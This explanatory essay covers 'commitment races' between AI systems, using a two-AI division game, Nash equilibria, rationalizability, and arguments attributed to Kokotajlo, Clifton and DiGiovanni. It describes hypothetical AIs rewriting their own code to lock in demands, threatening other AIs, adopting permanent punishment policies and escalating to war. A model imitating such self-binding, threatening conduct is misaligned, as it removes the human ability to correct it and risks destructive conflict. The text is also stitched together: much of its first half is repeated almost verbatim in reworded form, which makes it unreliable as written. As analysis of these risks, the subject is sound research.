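# Focal points, norms and built-in commitments that could keep AI systems from risky early commitments

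## How can an early commitment be reasonable for each AI and disastrous for both?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so it decides with less knowledge and thought than it otherwise would. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI safety researchers took it up because software may be able to bind itself more firmly than people can. A negotiator who swears never to accept less than a certain share can still change her mind when the talks collapse. An AI system might rewrite its own code so that it can't change its mind, then let another system inspect the code. Two such AIs could each lock in a demand before learning the other's, and if the demands turned out to be incompatible, neither could back down.

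Researchers have looked for ways to prevent such a clash or make it less harmful. Some hope that one division will stand out so plainly that both AIs expect it. Others propose a shared standard of fairness, norms about when and how to commit, or commitments that developers build in beforehand in case the AIs make incompatible demands. All of these proposals address the same problem in game theory, and one small example is enough to show most of it.

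### Two AIs divide 100 units

Alice and Bob are two AIs that have to divide 100 units of something both want, such as computing power. Each locks in a demand of 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each AI gets what it demanded. Otherwise, the deal collapses and both get 0. What Alice "believes" is shorthand for the probabilities on which her choice of demand depends, so the argument works whether or not an AI has a mind. The table lists Alice's share first.

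| | Bob demands 30 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Alice demands 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice demands 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Going from a collapsed deal to any of the six successful ones is a Pareto improvement, and so is going from 30 for Alice and 50 for Bob to 50 each. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The table has three efficient outcomes: 70 for Alice and 30 for Bob, 50 each, and 30 for Alice and 70 for Bob. Each shares out all 100 units, so one AI can gain only if the other loses. They rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so they face a bargaining problem, which is a situation with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently.

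Alice and Bob's problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which police question two prisoners separately. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. They have nothing to haggle over, since joint silence is the only outcome that both prefer to joint testimony, but they have no way to hold each other to it. As Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, both would like to write a binding contract to cooperate, which would solve their problem. Alice and Bob can already bind themselves as firmly as they like, but they disagree about which of six outcomes to choose, all of which are better for both than a collapse.

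A closer relative is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other; a driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Take the demand of 50 out of the table and what remains is very nearly Chicken, with 30 as the swerve and 70 as driving straight on. (In Chicken proper, a driver who swerves is a little better off if the other swerves too, whereas a demand of 30 brings 30 either way.)

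Chicken is also the usual illustration of what a commitment can do. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to, provided he would rather lose face than die. A commitment is any step that binds an agent's later behaviour, and for an AI it could include a change to its goals or to its way of deciding. To influence the other party, it must also be credible, meaning that the other party has good reason to believe the agent will carry it out. If Alice merely announces that she will take 70 or nothing, Bob can reply that she would surely rather take 30 than nothing, and demand 70 himself. He can't make that reply if he can read in her code that she has no way to accept 30. The other party must also be aware of the commitment. If the other driver is blindfolded, throwing out the wheel doesn't influence him, but it still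 makes a crash more likely because she can't swerve.

### Demands that are rational one by one

Which demand should a rational Alice make? The standard tool for such questions is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which is best against the others actually played. Alice does best to demand 70 if Bob demands 30, since she then gets everything he leaves. Against a demand of 50 her best demand is 50, and against 70 it is 30, because 30 is better than nothing. Bob's position mirrors hers. So there are three equilibria in which neither AI randomises, and they are the three efficient splits. The clash of 70 with 70 is no equilibrium, since each AI would have done better by demanding 30. (There are equilibria with randomising too, and those are less comforting. If each AI demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7, neither can gain by doing anything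 else, and they clash about a third of the time.)

Rational agents do not always reach one of the three peaceful equilibria, because an equilibrium depends on both demands and each AI controls only its own. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) argues that players who choose without knowing each other's choices can respond only to what they expect the others to do. On Bernheim's account, rationality requires that a choice follow from a consistent set of beliefs, but not that those beliefs be correct. Correctness is an extra assumption about psychology, which he considered plausible in some games, implausible in others, and especially doubtful where a game has more than one equilibrium. Even if Alice and Bob are both disposed to expect an equilibrium, they may expect different ones among the three.

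Letting the AIs talk first and agree on 50 each may not solve the problem. Bernheim accepts that players who have agreed on an equilibrium will normally keep to it, because each expects the other to. But he adds in a footnote that the talks are presumably a game too, so appealing to an agreement may beg the question. This seems right for Alice and Bob. If they disagree about which split to have, they can also disagree about which split to agree on, and a commitment made beforehand will shape the talks. Logic alone doesn't solve the problem when the game is repeated either. Players who know they will meet again are playing one larger game, and in Bernheim's view they still choose their strategies for it without knowing what the other will choose.

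If all we know is that Alice and Bob are rational and that both know it, we can say that Alice's demand is rationalizable, meaning that it is best given some belief about Bob that is consistent with his being rational. Bernheim developed this concept, and Pearce (1984) reached it independently in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. The later paper *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* defines it in steps. A strategy is justifiable if it is the best one given some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if that belief gives weight only to the other player's justifiable strategies, which must themselves be justified by beliefs that give weight only to justifiable strategies, and so on without end.

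Demanding 70 is Alice's best choice if she expects Bob to demand 30. A rational Bob would demand 30 if he expected her to demand 70, and he would expect that if he supposed that she expects 30 from him. This reasoning is circular, and Bernheim shows that every strategy in such a circle of best replies is rationalizable. Demands of 70 and 30 are therefore both rationalizable for Alice, and so is 50, because it is the best reply to itself. The same is true for Bob, so the two can clash by both demanding 70 even though neither demand can be faulted on its own. As Pearce notes in the abstract of his paper, combinations of rationalizable strategies are not always Nash equilibria.

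If the AIs could also demand 20, the test would exclude it, because a demand of 30 is just as safe and brings more, whatever an AI believes about the other. But the test excludes none of 30, 50 and 70, so it doesn't help predict what Alice and Bob will do. Bernheim saw the abundance of rationalizable strategies as a severe problem for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. The result does show that rational agents can get into the clash, though how often they would depends on what they believe.

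### What Alice expects, and what happens

Circles of certainty such as "she is sure that he is sure that she will" are unrealistic, as Bernheim says of his own examples. More plausibly, Alice is unsure what Bob will demand. Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to his demanding 30, 0.1 to 50 and 0.3 to 70. Demanding 70 succeeds only if Bob demands 30, so it is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 units to her on average. Demanding 50 succeeds if Bob demands 30 or 50, so it is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35. Demanding 30 always succeeds, so it is worth 30. She therefore demands 70, which has the highest average payoff.

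If Bob has the same probabilities about her, he does the same calculation and also demands 70. The demands add up to 140, so both get 0.

Alice's choice was good ex ante, that is, given what she knew when she made it, because no other demand had a higher expected value. It was bad ex post, given what actually happened, because demanding 30 would have got her 30 units. People who find it absurd that two intelligent agents could end up with nothing are usually judging ex post, but the agents have to choose ex ante.

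Alice's best demand depends on what she expects Bob to demand. Demanding 70 beats demanding 30 if she thinks the chance that Bob demands 30 is above three in seven. To beat demanding 50 as well, that chance must be more than two and a half times the chance that he demands 50. So she has to think that Bob is fairly likely to give way and much less likely to insist on an even split. If she thought he was by far most likely to demand 50, she would demand 50 too, and two AIs with that belief would each get 50. Much of the hope for remedies rests on this sensitivity, because anything that moves both AIs' expectations toward the same split also moves their demands.

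There is something odd about the case, all the same. Bob reasons exactly as Alice does, and she gives only 0.3 to the demand that such reasoning leads to. Had she known his probabilities she could have done his sum for him, foreseen the 70 and demanded 30. So at least part of what she believes about him is mistaken. But the mistake need not be a stupid one. Imagine that of all the AIs she might meet, six in ten really do demand 30, one in ten demands 50 and three in ten demand 70. Her beliefs are then perfectly calibrated, a demand of 70 really does earn her 42 on average, and it still fails in four meetings out of ten. An AI that reasons as she does is simply among those against which it fails. Nor is it clear that she would want to be better informed about Bob, since what she would have learned in this case is that she had better settle for 30. (Why an AI might decline to look before it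 commits is a matter of its own.)

Clifton places this kind of failure in a wider account of why rational agents fight, which builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war. He calls a conflict costly if all the parties would have preferred some other outcome (that is, if it is inefficient ex post). Sometimes the cause is private information: a country that does not know how hard its neighbour will resist may gamble on an attack. Sometimes the parties cannot bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, as when a rising power cannot credibly promise not to exploit its later strength. Neither cause applies to Alice and Bob, because each knows exactly what every outcome is worth to the other and can bind itself to anything. Their conflict is an example of what Clifton calls miscoordination, and incompatible commitments are his central example of it. Miscoordination also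 occurs in Chicken when both drivers think it likely enough that the other will swerve.

AIs might be better than people at proving what they know and at keeping their word, and Clifton thinks this could remove much of the conflict that comes from secrets or broken promises. It would not remove incompatible commitments, because AIs will sometimes have to commit while uncertain what the others have committed to. Clifton warns that a greater ability to commit could even make this kind of conflict more likely. In the table's example, Alice and Bob could still negotiate after a demand of 70 if they were able to back down once they saw that their demands clashed.

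### The race to commit

So far, each AI has committed without knowing the other's demand, so timing hasn't mattered. But if Bob learns before committing that Alice has irrevocably demanded 70, his best reply is to demand 30, and Alice gets 70. If Alice instead learns before committing that Bob has irrevocably demanded 70, she gets 30. Either AI therefore gets 40 more units by going first than by going second.

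*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) bases a general warning about advanced AI on this advantage. Its argument concerns "consequentialists", a term Kokotajlo uses more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how the present situation came about. If Bob is such an agent, he will take 30 over 0 even though Alice created his predicament on purpose. Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats themselves. If all the agents are like this, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

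In daily life, reputation keeps this in check. Even a coldly calculating child will not hand over his lunch money if he expects that doing so will attract more bullies. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that to be enough. He adds that the first mover's advantage can survive even when the parties meet repeatedly, and cites the folk theorem, a result about repeated games which says, roughly, that a wide range of outcomes can be stable if the players expect punishment for departing from them. The theorem shows that a lopsided split can last, but not whether the agent that committed first will be the one to profit.

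In this argument, Kokotajlo says, "first" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, each along its own subjective timeline. An agent yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose Alice locks in a demand for 70 on Monday, and Bob locks in 70 on Tuesday without having heard about hers. Alice was first by the clock, but it did her no good because Bob didn't know. Now suppose that on Monday Alice instead studies Bob's code, works out that he will lock in 70 on Tuesday whatever happens, and settles for 30. Bob has profited from a commitment he had not yet made. An AI can therefore lose the race by thinking about the other side.

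Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is worst in acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate adjust to each other by working out what the others would do. An agent can't bluff there, because the others are in effect reading its thoughts, and while it keeps thinking it might discover another agent's commitment and have to yield to it. Such agents also have a strong reason to become updateless, which means following from then on the policy they would have chosen before learning particular facts. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once. Whether acausal bargaining will ever matter in practice is disputed, and he does not claim to know. Even without it, the pressure to commit early exists in any setting where one AI can learn what another has committed to do.

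The disaster comes when two agents each commit without knowing of the other's commitment, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs (AI systems able to do most of the mental work that people do) commit to protect themselves, not out of greed. After thinking for a while about game theory, they see that they are open to bullying and modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are formal rules for choosing a fair division, and they do not always choose the same one. When the AGIs meet years later, each finds that the other meets its definition of a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

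In the running example, Alice might think 50 each is fair, while Bob thinks a difference in their needs makes 70 for him and 30 for her fair. Alice demands 50, Bob demands 70, and both get 0, although neither asked for more than it considers its due. I think this case is harder than the steering wheels because the two AGIs adopted the obvious protection against being a pushover, which is to commit to never giving in.

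## How can an early commitment be reasonable for each AI and disastrous for both?

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, and so commits with less knowledge and thought than it would otherwise have brought to the decision. The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI safety researchers took it up because software may be able to bind itself more firmly than people can. A human negotiator who swears never to accept less than a certain share can still change her mind when the talks collapse, but an AI system might rewrite itself so that it can't, and then let another system inspect the code. Two such AIs could each lock in a demand before learning the other's, and if the demands were incompatible, neither could back down.

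Researchers have looked for ways to prevent such a clash or reduce its damage. Some hope that one division will stand out so plainly that both AIs expect it. Others look to a standard of fairness that the AIs share, norms about when and how to commit, or commitments that developers build in beforehand in case the demands are incompatible. All of these proposals address the same problem in game theory, and one small example explains most of it.

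### Two AIs divide 100 units

Alice and Bob are two AIs that have to divide 100 units of something both want, such as computing power. Each locks in a demand of 30, 50 or 70 without knowing the other's. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each AI gets what it demanded. If they add up to more, both get 0. Alice's "beliefs" are shorthand for the probabilities her choice of demand depends on, and the argument works the same whether or not an AI has a mind. The table lists Alice's share first.

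| | Bob demands 30 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Alice demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Going from a collapsed deal to any of the six successful ones is a Pareto improvement, and so is going from 30 for Alice and 50 for Bob to 50 each. Once the AIs have shared out all 100 units, no Pareto improvement is possible, because whatever one gains the other loses. Such outcomes are called efficient, and the table has three: 70 for Alice and 30 for Bob, 50 each, and 30 for Alice and 70 for Bob. Alice likes the 70/30 split best and Bob likes it least. A situation like this, with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently, is called a bargaining problem.

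Alice and Bob's problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. In that puzzle, the police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept silent. The prisoners have nothing to bargain over, since joint silence is the only outcome that both prefer to joint testimony, but they have no way to hold each other to it. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that both would like to write a binding contract to cooperate, which would solve their problem. Alice and Bob can bind themselves as firmly as they like, but six different outcomes would be better for both than a collapse, and they disagree about which one to choose.

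A closer relative is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other; a driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Take the demand of 50 out of the table and what remains is very nearly Chicken, with 30 as the swerve and 70 as driving straight on. (In Chicken proper, a driver who swerves is a little better off if the other swerves too, whereas a demand of 30 brings 30 either way.)

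Chicken is also the usual example of what a commitment can do. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver, who would rather lose face than die, has to. A commitment is any step that binds an agent's later behaviour, and for an AI it could include a change to its goals or to how it makes decisions. To influence the other party, a commitment must also be credible, meaning that the other party has good reason to believe the agent will carry it out. If Alice only announces that she will take 70 or nothing, Bob can reply that she would surely rather take 30 than nothing, and demand 70 himself. If he can read in her code that she has no way to accept 30, that reply no longer works. A driver who throws out her wheel in front of a blindfolded opponent does not influence him, but she still loses the ability to swerve.

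### Demands that are rational one by one

Which demand should a rational Alice make? The standard tool for such questions is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which is best against the others actually played. Alice does best to demand 70 if Bob demands 30, since she then gets everything he leaves. Against a demand of 50 her best demand is 50, and against 70 it is 30, because 30 is better than nothing. Bob's position mirrors hers. So there are three equilibria in which neither AI randomises, and they are the three efficient splits. The clash of 70 with 70 is no equilibrium, since each AI would have done better by demanding 30. (There are equilibria with randomising too, and those are less comforting. If each AI demands 30 with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7, neither can gain by doing anything else, and they clash about a third of the time.)

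Rational agents can miss all three peaceful equilibria, because an equilibrium depends on both demands and each AI controls only one. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued against the economics of his day that rationality does not guarantee equilibrium. Players who choose without knowing each other's choices can respond only to what they expect the others to do. On his account, rationality requires a choice to follow from a consistent set of beliefs, but that those beliefs are also correct is an extra assumption about psychology. He thought this assumption plausible in some games and implausible in others, and especially doubtful in games with more than one equilibrium. Even if Alice and Bob are both disposed to expect one of their three equilibria, they may expect different ones.

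Talking first and agreeing on 50 each may not solve the AIs' problem. Bernheim accepts that players who have agreed on an equilibrium will normally keep to it, because each expects the other to. But he adds in a footnote that the talks are presumably a game too, so appealing to an agreement may beg the question. This seems right for Alice and Bob. If they disagree about the split, they can carry that disagreement into the talks, and an AI that commits beforehand will shape them. Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem by logic alone either. Players who know they will meet again are playing one larger game, and they choose their strategy for it in the same ignorance.

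If we know only that Alice and Bob are rational and that both know it, we can conclude that Alice's demand is rationalizable, meaning that it is best given some belief about Bob that is consistent with his being rational. Bernheim developed this concept, and Pearce (1984) reached it independently in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. The later paper *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* defines it in steps. A strategy is justifiable if it is the best one given some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalizable if that belief gives weight only to strategies of the other player that are themselves justifiable, by beliefs that again give weight only to justifiable strategies, and so on without end.

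Demanding 70 is Alice's best choice if she expects Bob to demand 30. A rational Bob would demand 30 if he expected her to demand 70, and he would expect that if he supposed that she expected 30 from him. This reasoning is circular, and Bernheim shows that every strategy in such a circle of best replies is rationalizable. Demands of 70 and 30 are therefore both rationalizable for Alice, and so is a demand of 50, which is the best reply to itself. The same is true for Bob, so the two can clash by both demanding 70 even though each demand is rationalizable. Pearce states the general fact that combinations of rationalizable strategies are not always Nash equilibria.

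If the AIs could also demand 20, the test would exclude that demand, because 30 is just as safe and brings more, so no belief would justify demanding 20. But the test excludes none of 30, 50 and 70, so it doesn't help predict what Alice and Bob will do. Bernheim himself saw the abundance of rationalizable strategies as a severe problem for predicting behaviour. The result does show that rational agents could end up in the clash, but how often they would depends on what they believe.

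### What Alice expects, and what happens

Circles of certainty ("she is sure that he is sure that she will") are unrealistic, as Bernheim admits of his own examples. Alice is more likely to be unsure what Bob will demand. Suppose she thinks he will demand 30 with probability 0.6, 50 with probability 0.1 and 70 with probability 0.3. If she demands 30, she always succeeds and gets 30 units. A demand of 50 succeeds if Bob demands 30 or 50, so it is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 units on average. A demand of 70 succeeds only if Bob demands 30, but it is worth the most on average, 0.6 × 70 = 42 units, so she demands 70.

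If Bob has the same probabilities about her, he makes the same calculation and also demands 70. The demands add up to 140, so both get 0.

Alice's choice was good ex ante, meaning given what she knew when she chose, because no other demand had a higher expected value. It was still a bad choice ex post, meaning given what happened, because demanding 30 would have brought her 30 units. Agents have to choose ex ante, so the fact that both ended up with nothing doesn't show that they chose unintelligently.

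Demanding 70 is better for Alice than demanding 30 if she thinks the chance that Bob demands 30 is above three in seven, or about 43 per cent. For 70 to be better than 50 as well, that chance must be more than two and a half times the chance that he demands 50. So she has to think that Bob is fairly likely to give way and much less likely to split evenly. If she thought 50 was by far his most likely demand, she would demand 50 herself, and two AIs with that belief would each get 50. Much of the hope for remedies comes from this dependence on expectations, because anything that moves both AIs' expectations toward the same split also moves their demands.

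Alice gives only a 0.3 probability to Bob demanding 70, even though he reasons exactly as she does. Had she known his probabilities, she could have predicted his demand and asked for 30. Her mistake about him could still be reasonable. Suppose that of all the AIs she might meet, six in ten demand 30, one in ten demands 50 and three in ten demand 70. Her beliefs then match the facts, and demanding 70 earns her 42 on average, but it still fails in four meetings out of ten. Those failures include meetings with AIs that reason as she does. It is also unclear whether she would want to know more about Bob, since in this case she would have learned that she had better settle for 30.

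Clifton fits this kind of failure into a wider account of why rational agents fight, which builds on James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war. Clifton calls a conflict costly if it is inefficient ex post, meaning that there is some other outcome all the parties would have preferred. Sometimes the cause is private information, and a country that does not know how hard its neighbour will resist may gamble on an attack. Sometimes the parties cannot bind themselves to a peaceful settlement, as when a country attacks a rising neighbour that has no way to promise restraint. Neither cause applies to Alice and Bob, because each knows exactly what every outcome is worth to the other and can bind itself to anything. Clifton calls their failure miscoordination, and incompatible commitments are the central example of it. Miscoordination also occurs in Chicken when both drivers think it likely enough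 that the other will swerve.

AIs may become much better than people at proving what they know and keeping their word, which Clifton considers a reason for optimism about conflicts caused by secrets or broken promises. But even AIs that are very good at both could make incompatible commitments, because they will sometimes have to commit while uncertain what the others have committed to. A greater ability to commit could even make this kind of conflict more likely. In the example, if Alice and Bob could back down after seeing that their demands clashed, a demand of 70 would only be an opening bid.

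### The race to commit

So far, each AI has committed without knowing the other's demand, so timing has not mattered. But if Bob learns before committing that Alice has irrevocably demanded 70, his best reply is to demand 30, and she gets 70. If the roles are reversed, Alice gets 30, so each AI gets 40 more units by going first than by going second.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, bases a general warning about advanced AI on this advantage. His argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses more narrowly than philosophers do, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how the present situation came about. If Bob is such an agent, it does not matter to him that Alice created his predicament on purpose. He can now get either 30 or 0, so he takes the 30. Kokotajlo calls consequentialists both "bullies" and "cowards"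 because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Where all the agents are like this, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the later ones do.

In daily life, reputation keeps this in check. Even a calculating child will not hand over his lunch money if he expects that doing so will bring more bullies tomorrow. Kokotajlo worries about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that to be enough. He adds that the first mover's advantage can survive even when the parties meet repeatedly, and he appeals to the folk theorem. Roughly, this theorem says that many different outcomes of a repeated game can be stable if the players expect punishment for departing from them. It shows that a lopsided split can last, but does not settle whether the agent that committed first will be the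 one to profit.

For Kokotajlo, who counts as "first" depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, each along its own subjective timeline. An agent yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose Alice locks in 70 on Monday and Bob, who hasn't heard about it, locks in 70 on Tuesday. Alice committed earlier, but it did her no good. Now suppose that on Monday Alice instead studies Bob's code, works out that he will lock in 70 on Tuesday whatever happens, and settles for 30. Bob has profited from a commitment he had not yet made. An AI can therefore lose the race by thinking about the other side.

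Kokotajlo sees a particularly dangerous form of the race to commit in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate but adjust to each other by working out what the others would do. An agent can't bluff there, because the others are in effect reading its thoughts, and if it thinks further, it may discover another agent's commitment. Such agents also have a strong reason to become updateless, which means following from then on the policy they would have chosen before learning particular facts. Kokotajlo likens this to making many commitments at once. He does not claim to know whether acausal bargaining will ever matter in practice. The pressure to commit early exists without it, wherever one AI can learn what another has bound itself to do.

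The disaster happens when two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo gives a more concrete example that doesn't involve greed. Two AGIs (systems with artificial general intelligence, able to do most of the mental work that people do) think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are two formal rules for picking the fair division, and they sometimes pick different ones. Years later the two AGIs meet, each judges the other a bully by its own definition, and neither can call off the war that follows.

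Alice might think it fair to split the 100 units equally, while Bob thinks it fair that he get 70 because their needs differ. Alice demands 50, Bob demands 70, and both get 0, although each asked only for what it considered fair. This case is more troubling than the steering wheels because both AGIs took the obvious step to avoid being pushovers, which was to commit to never giving in.

In reply to the objection that capable agents would see this coming, Kokotajlo agrees that AGIs will want to learn and think before they do anything drastic, but says the wish to influence others will push them to commit much sooner than is good for them. At that point they may be less wise than their designers, at least in the respects that matter. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows until one of them takes it. Each player does best by taking the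 pot just before the other would.

Kokotajlo also answers the objection that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people, and so should be no more common among AGIs. He gives several reasons for thinking AGIs more exposed. People cannot bind themselves for life at will, whereas an AGI may only have to alter its code. It could, for instance, adopt the policy known as Grim Trigger, which punishes a single offence forever. It could also make such a commitment credible far more easily. He illustrates this with a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine that child able to commit credibly to anything. Some AGIs may be hard to retaliate against, and so have less to fear from making threats. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats can be more devastating and partly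 because an AGI may doubt that it lives among powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. Besides, people do carry out brutal threats, especially where no authority can stop them, and developers should want AGIs to do so less than people do.

These arguments about what AGIs could do have no experiments behind them, and some are stronger than others. It seems hard to deny that software can change itself in ways a person cannot. It is less certain that AIs could easily make their commitments credible, at least early on. Clifton describes a possible stage in which AIs can already start destructive conflicts but cannot yet examine one another's inner workings. An AI that can bind itself but cannot show that it has done so is in the same position as the driver whose opponent wears a blindfold. Alice's commitment to demand 70 then has no influence on Bob, and they both still lose the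 deal if he demands more than 30. She then has less to gain from racing to commit, though she can still blunder into a clash.

Kokotajlo warns at the start of his essay that its claims are strong, vague and weakly held. He presents disastrous commitments as a risk rather than the default outcome, but thinks the stakes deserve far more thought than people had given them. He hopes that an AGI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments and so be unable to hurt anyone, but he advises against counting on it. He is not certain that the problem is a big one, though he suspects that solving bargaining could turn out to matter even more than giving AIs the right values. According to a note he added, by September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

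People still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), relied on the idea that an AI can easily resist such influence by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and made a smaller claim instead, that if both sides race anyway and their commitments overlap only a little, the proposed scheme might keep that overlap from escalating.

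## Why would capable AIs not simply wait, or reason their way to the same deal?

Alice and Bob clashed because each committed to a fixed demand without knowing the other's. That seems odd for two very capable systems. Bob could wait until Alice has committed and then fit his demand to hers. He could commit to something cleverer than a fixed demand, such as a rule for backing down. Or each could work out that they are in the same position and that 50 each is the obvious answer. If any of these worked reliably, only AIs of middling intelligence would have to worry about commitment races.

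### What each AI can do before the bargaining starts

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes a setting in which AIs have all of these options. It has two phases, before and after a moment called T. After T, Alice and Bob bargain. Each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise, each does what it said it would do.

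At this stage, each AI follows a bargaining procedure, called a program, which can take the other side's program as an input. This allows conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept that. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. T is the first moment when each AI knows exactly which program the other has committed to.

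Any racing happens before T, when an AI can make three kinds of move. It can commit to a whole program or to a constraint on one ("never accept less than 50"), and try to let the other AI know. It can open or close an information channel, such as a server both AIs trust, through which it would learn about the other's commitments. Or it can prepare, which covers everything else, including thinking further and working on better ways to make commitments credible. An AI that fears committing too late can commit to a little now and settle the rest when it knows more.

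Closing a channel can discourage the other side from committing early. Suppose Alice wants to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to anyone that she will. Meanwhile, Bob might lock in a high demand, which benefits him only if she hears of it and adapts. If Bob can see that Alice has closed her channel, he no longer has that reason to commit. DiGiovanni admits that this is risky, since Bob might be doing the same to her.

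Some of the model's assumptions make peace easier than it would be in reality. All commitments are fully credible and there is no private information, which rules out two of the causes of war on Clifton's list. Other simplifications make peace harder. Only two AIs interact at a time, so reputation can't restrain them, and the model leaves out their developers' choices. DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs commit simultaneously, share a way of making decisions, or hold accurate beliefs about each other before T.

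### Why not look first?

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a later post from 2026, DiGiovanni considers three ways AIs with these abilities might try to guarantee that their demands are compatible, and finds a gap in each.

Suppose a trusted server holds Alice's program, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. If he still has the beliefs from the opening example, reading it seems like a good idea. He would always choose the best reply, so there would never be a conflict, and he would get 0.6 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 56 units on average. If he demands 70 without reading it, he gets 42 on average, with a 40 per cent chance of conflict.

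But Alice can foresee that Bob might look, and add a clause to her program that demands 70 if he accessed the server before locking in his own program. An AI that looks probably does so to adapt to what it sees, so a high demand is fairly safe against it. (If she can't write such a clause, DiGiovanni notes, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob accesses it.) Looking then gets Bob a certain 30, which is less than the 42 he can expect on average from demanding 70 without looking.

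Bob can't know in advance whether the clause is there. On these numbers, he does better not to look if he thinks it is more than 54 per cent likely to be there.

A milder clause could suit Alice too, but it would attract Bob only if she could prove it to him separately, through a channel he is willing to open. If she demanded only 50 from an AI that had looked, Bob could get a sure 50 by looking, which is better than his gamble, and she would also get 50. But he can't read the clause until he has looked, and once he has, she gets more by demanding 70.

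Whether Bob refuses to look depends, as DiGiovanni says, on his values, his tolerance for risk and his beliefs about how a conflict would go. If Bob valued units by their square root, so that each extra unit mattered less than the last, he would take the sure 30. He would also take it if a conflict destroyed more than 30 units of what he already had. The AIs to worry about are those that find a gamble at these odds attractive.

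### Why not back down when the demands clash?

Bob could stay blind and choose a more flexible program that demands 70 but drops to 30 if that is incompatible with what Alice's program demands. If Alice ignores this feature, his program is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 units on average. But her program can take his as an input, so she has a reason to add a clause that demands 70 if Bob's program lowers its demand after a clash, which would put Bob back at 30.

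| What Bob does | Alice's program doesn't exploit it | Alice's program exploits it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks first, then makes the best reply | 56 on average, no conflict | 30, no conflict |
| Demands 70, drops to 30 after a clash | 54 on average, no conflict | 30, no conflict |
| Demands 70 blind and never yields | 42 on average, 40% conflict | 42 on average, 40% conflict |

An even chance of meeting the exploiting clause is enough to make the stubborn program as good for Bob as the flexible one. Flexibility is also wasteful when both AIs have it. If each starts at 70 and drops to 30, they leave 40 units on the table, though that is much better than a collapse. (Renegotiation programs, one of the built-in commitments that developers could prepare, avoid the trap by changing nothing for a counterpart that raises its demands in response.)

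DiGiovanni's argument explains how capable AIs could fail to coordinate, but he rejects the stronger claims that they inevitably will or that it is rational for them to. He also warns against reducing the argument to a slogan such as "never move second". Learning about Alice harms Bob only if her program is likely to treat him worse in response, which depends on what he learns and what he does with it.

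### Would they reason alike?

The AIs might reach the same deal without looking at each other. Under some decision theories, called acausal, an agent should consider what its choice implies about the choices of similar agents, even if it can't cause them. Suppose Alice is sure that Bob reasons exactly as she does. She then expects him to demand whatever she demands. Demanding 70 would get her nothing and demanding 50 would get her 50, so she demands 50.

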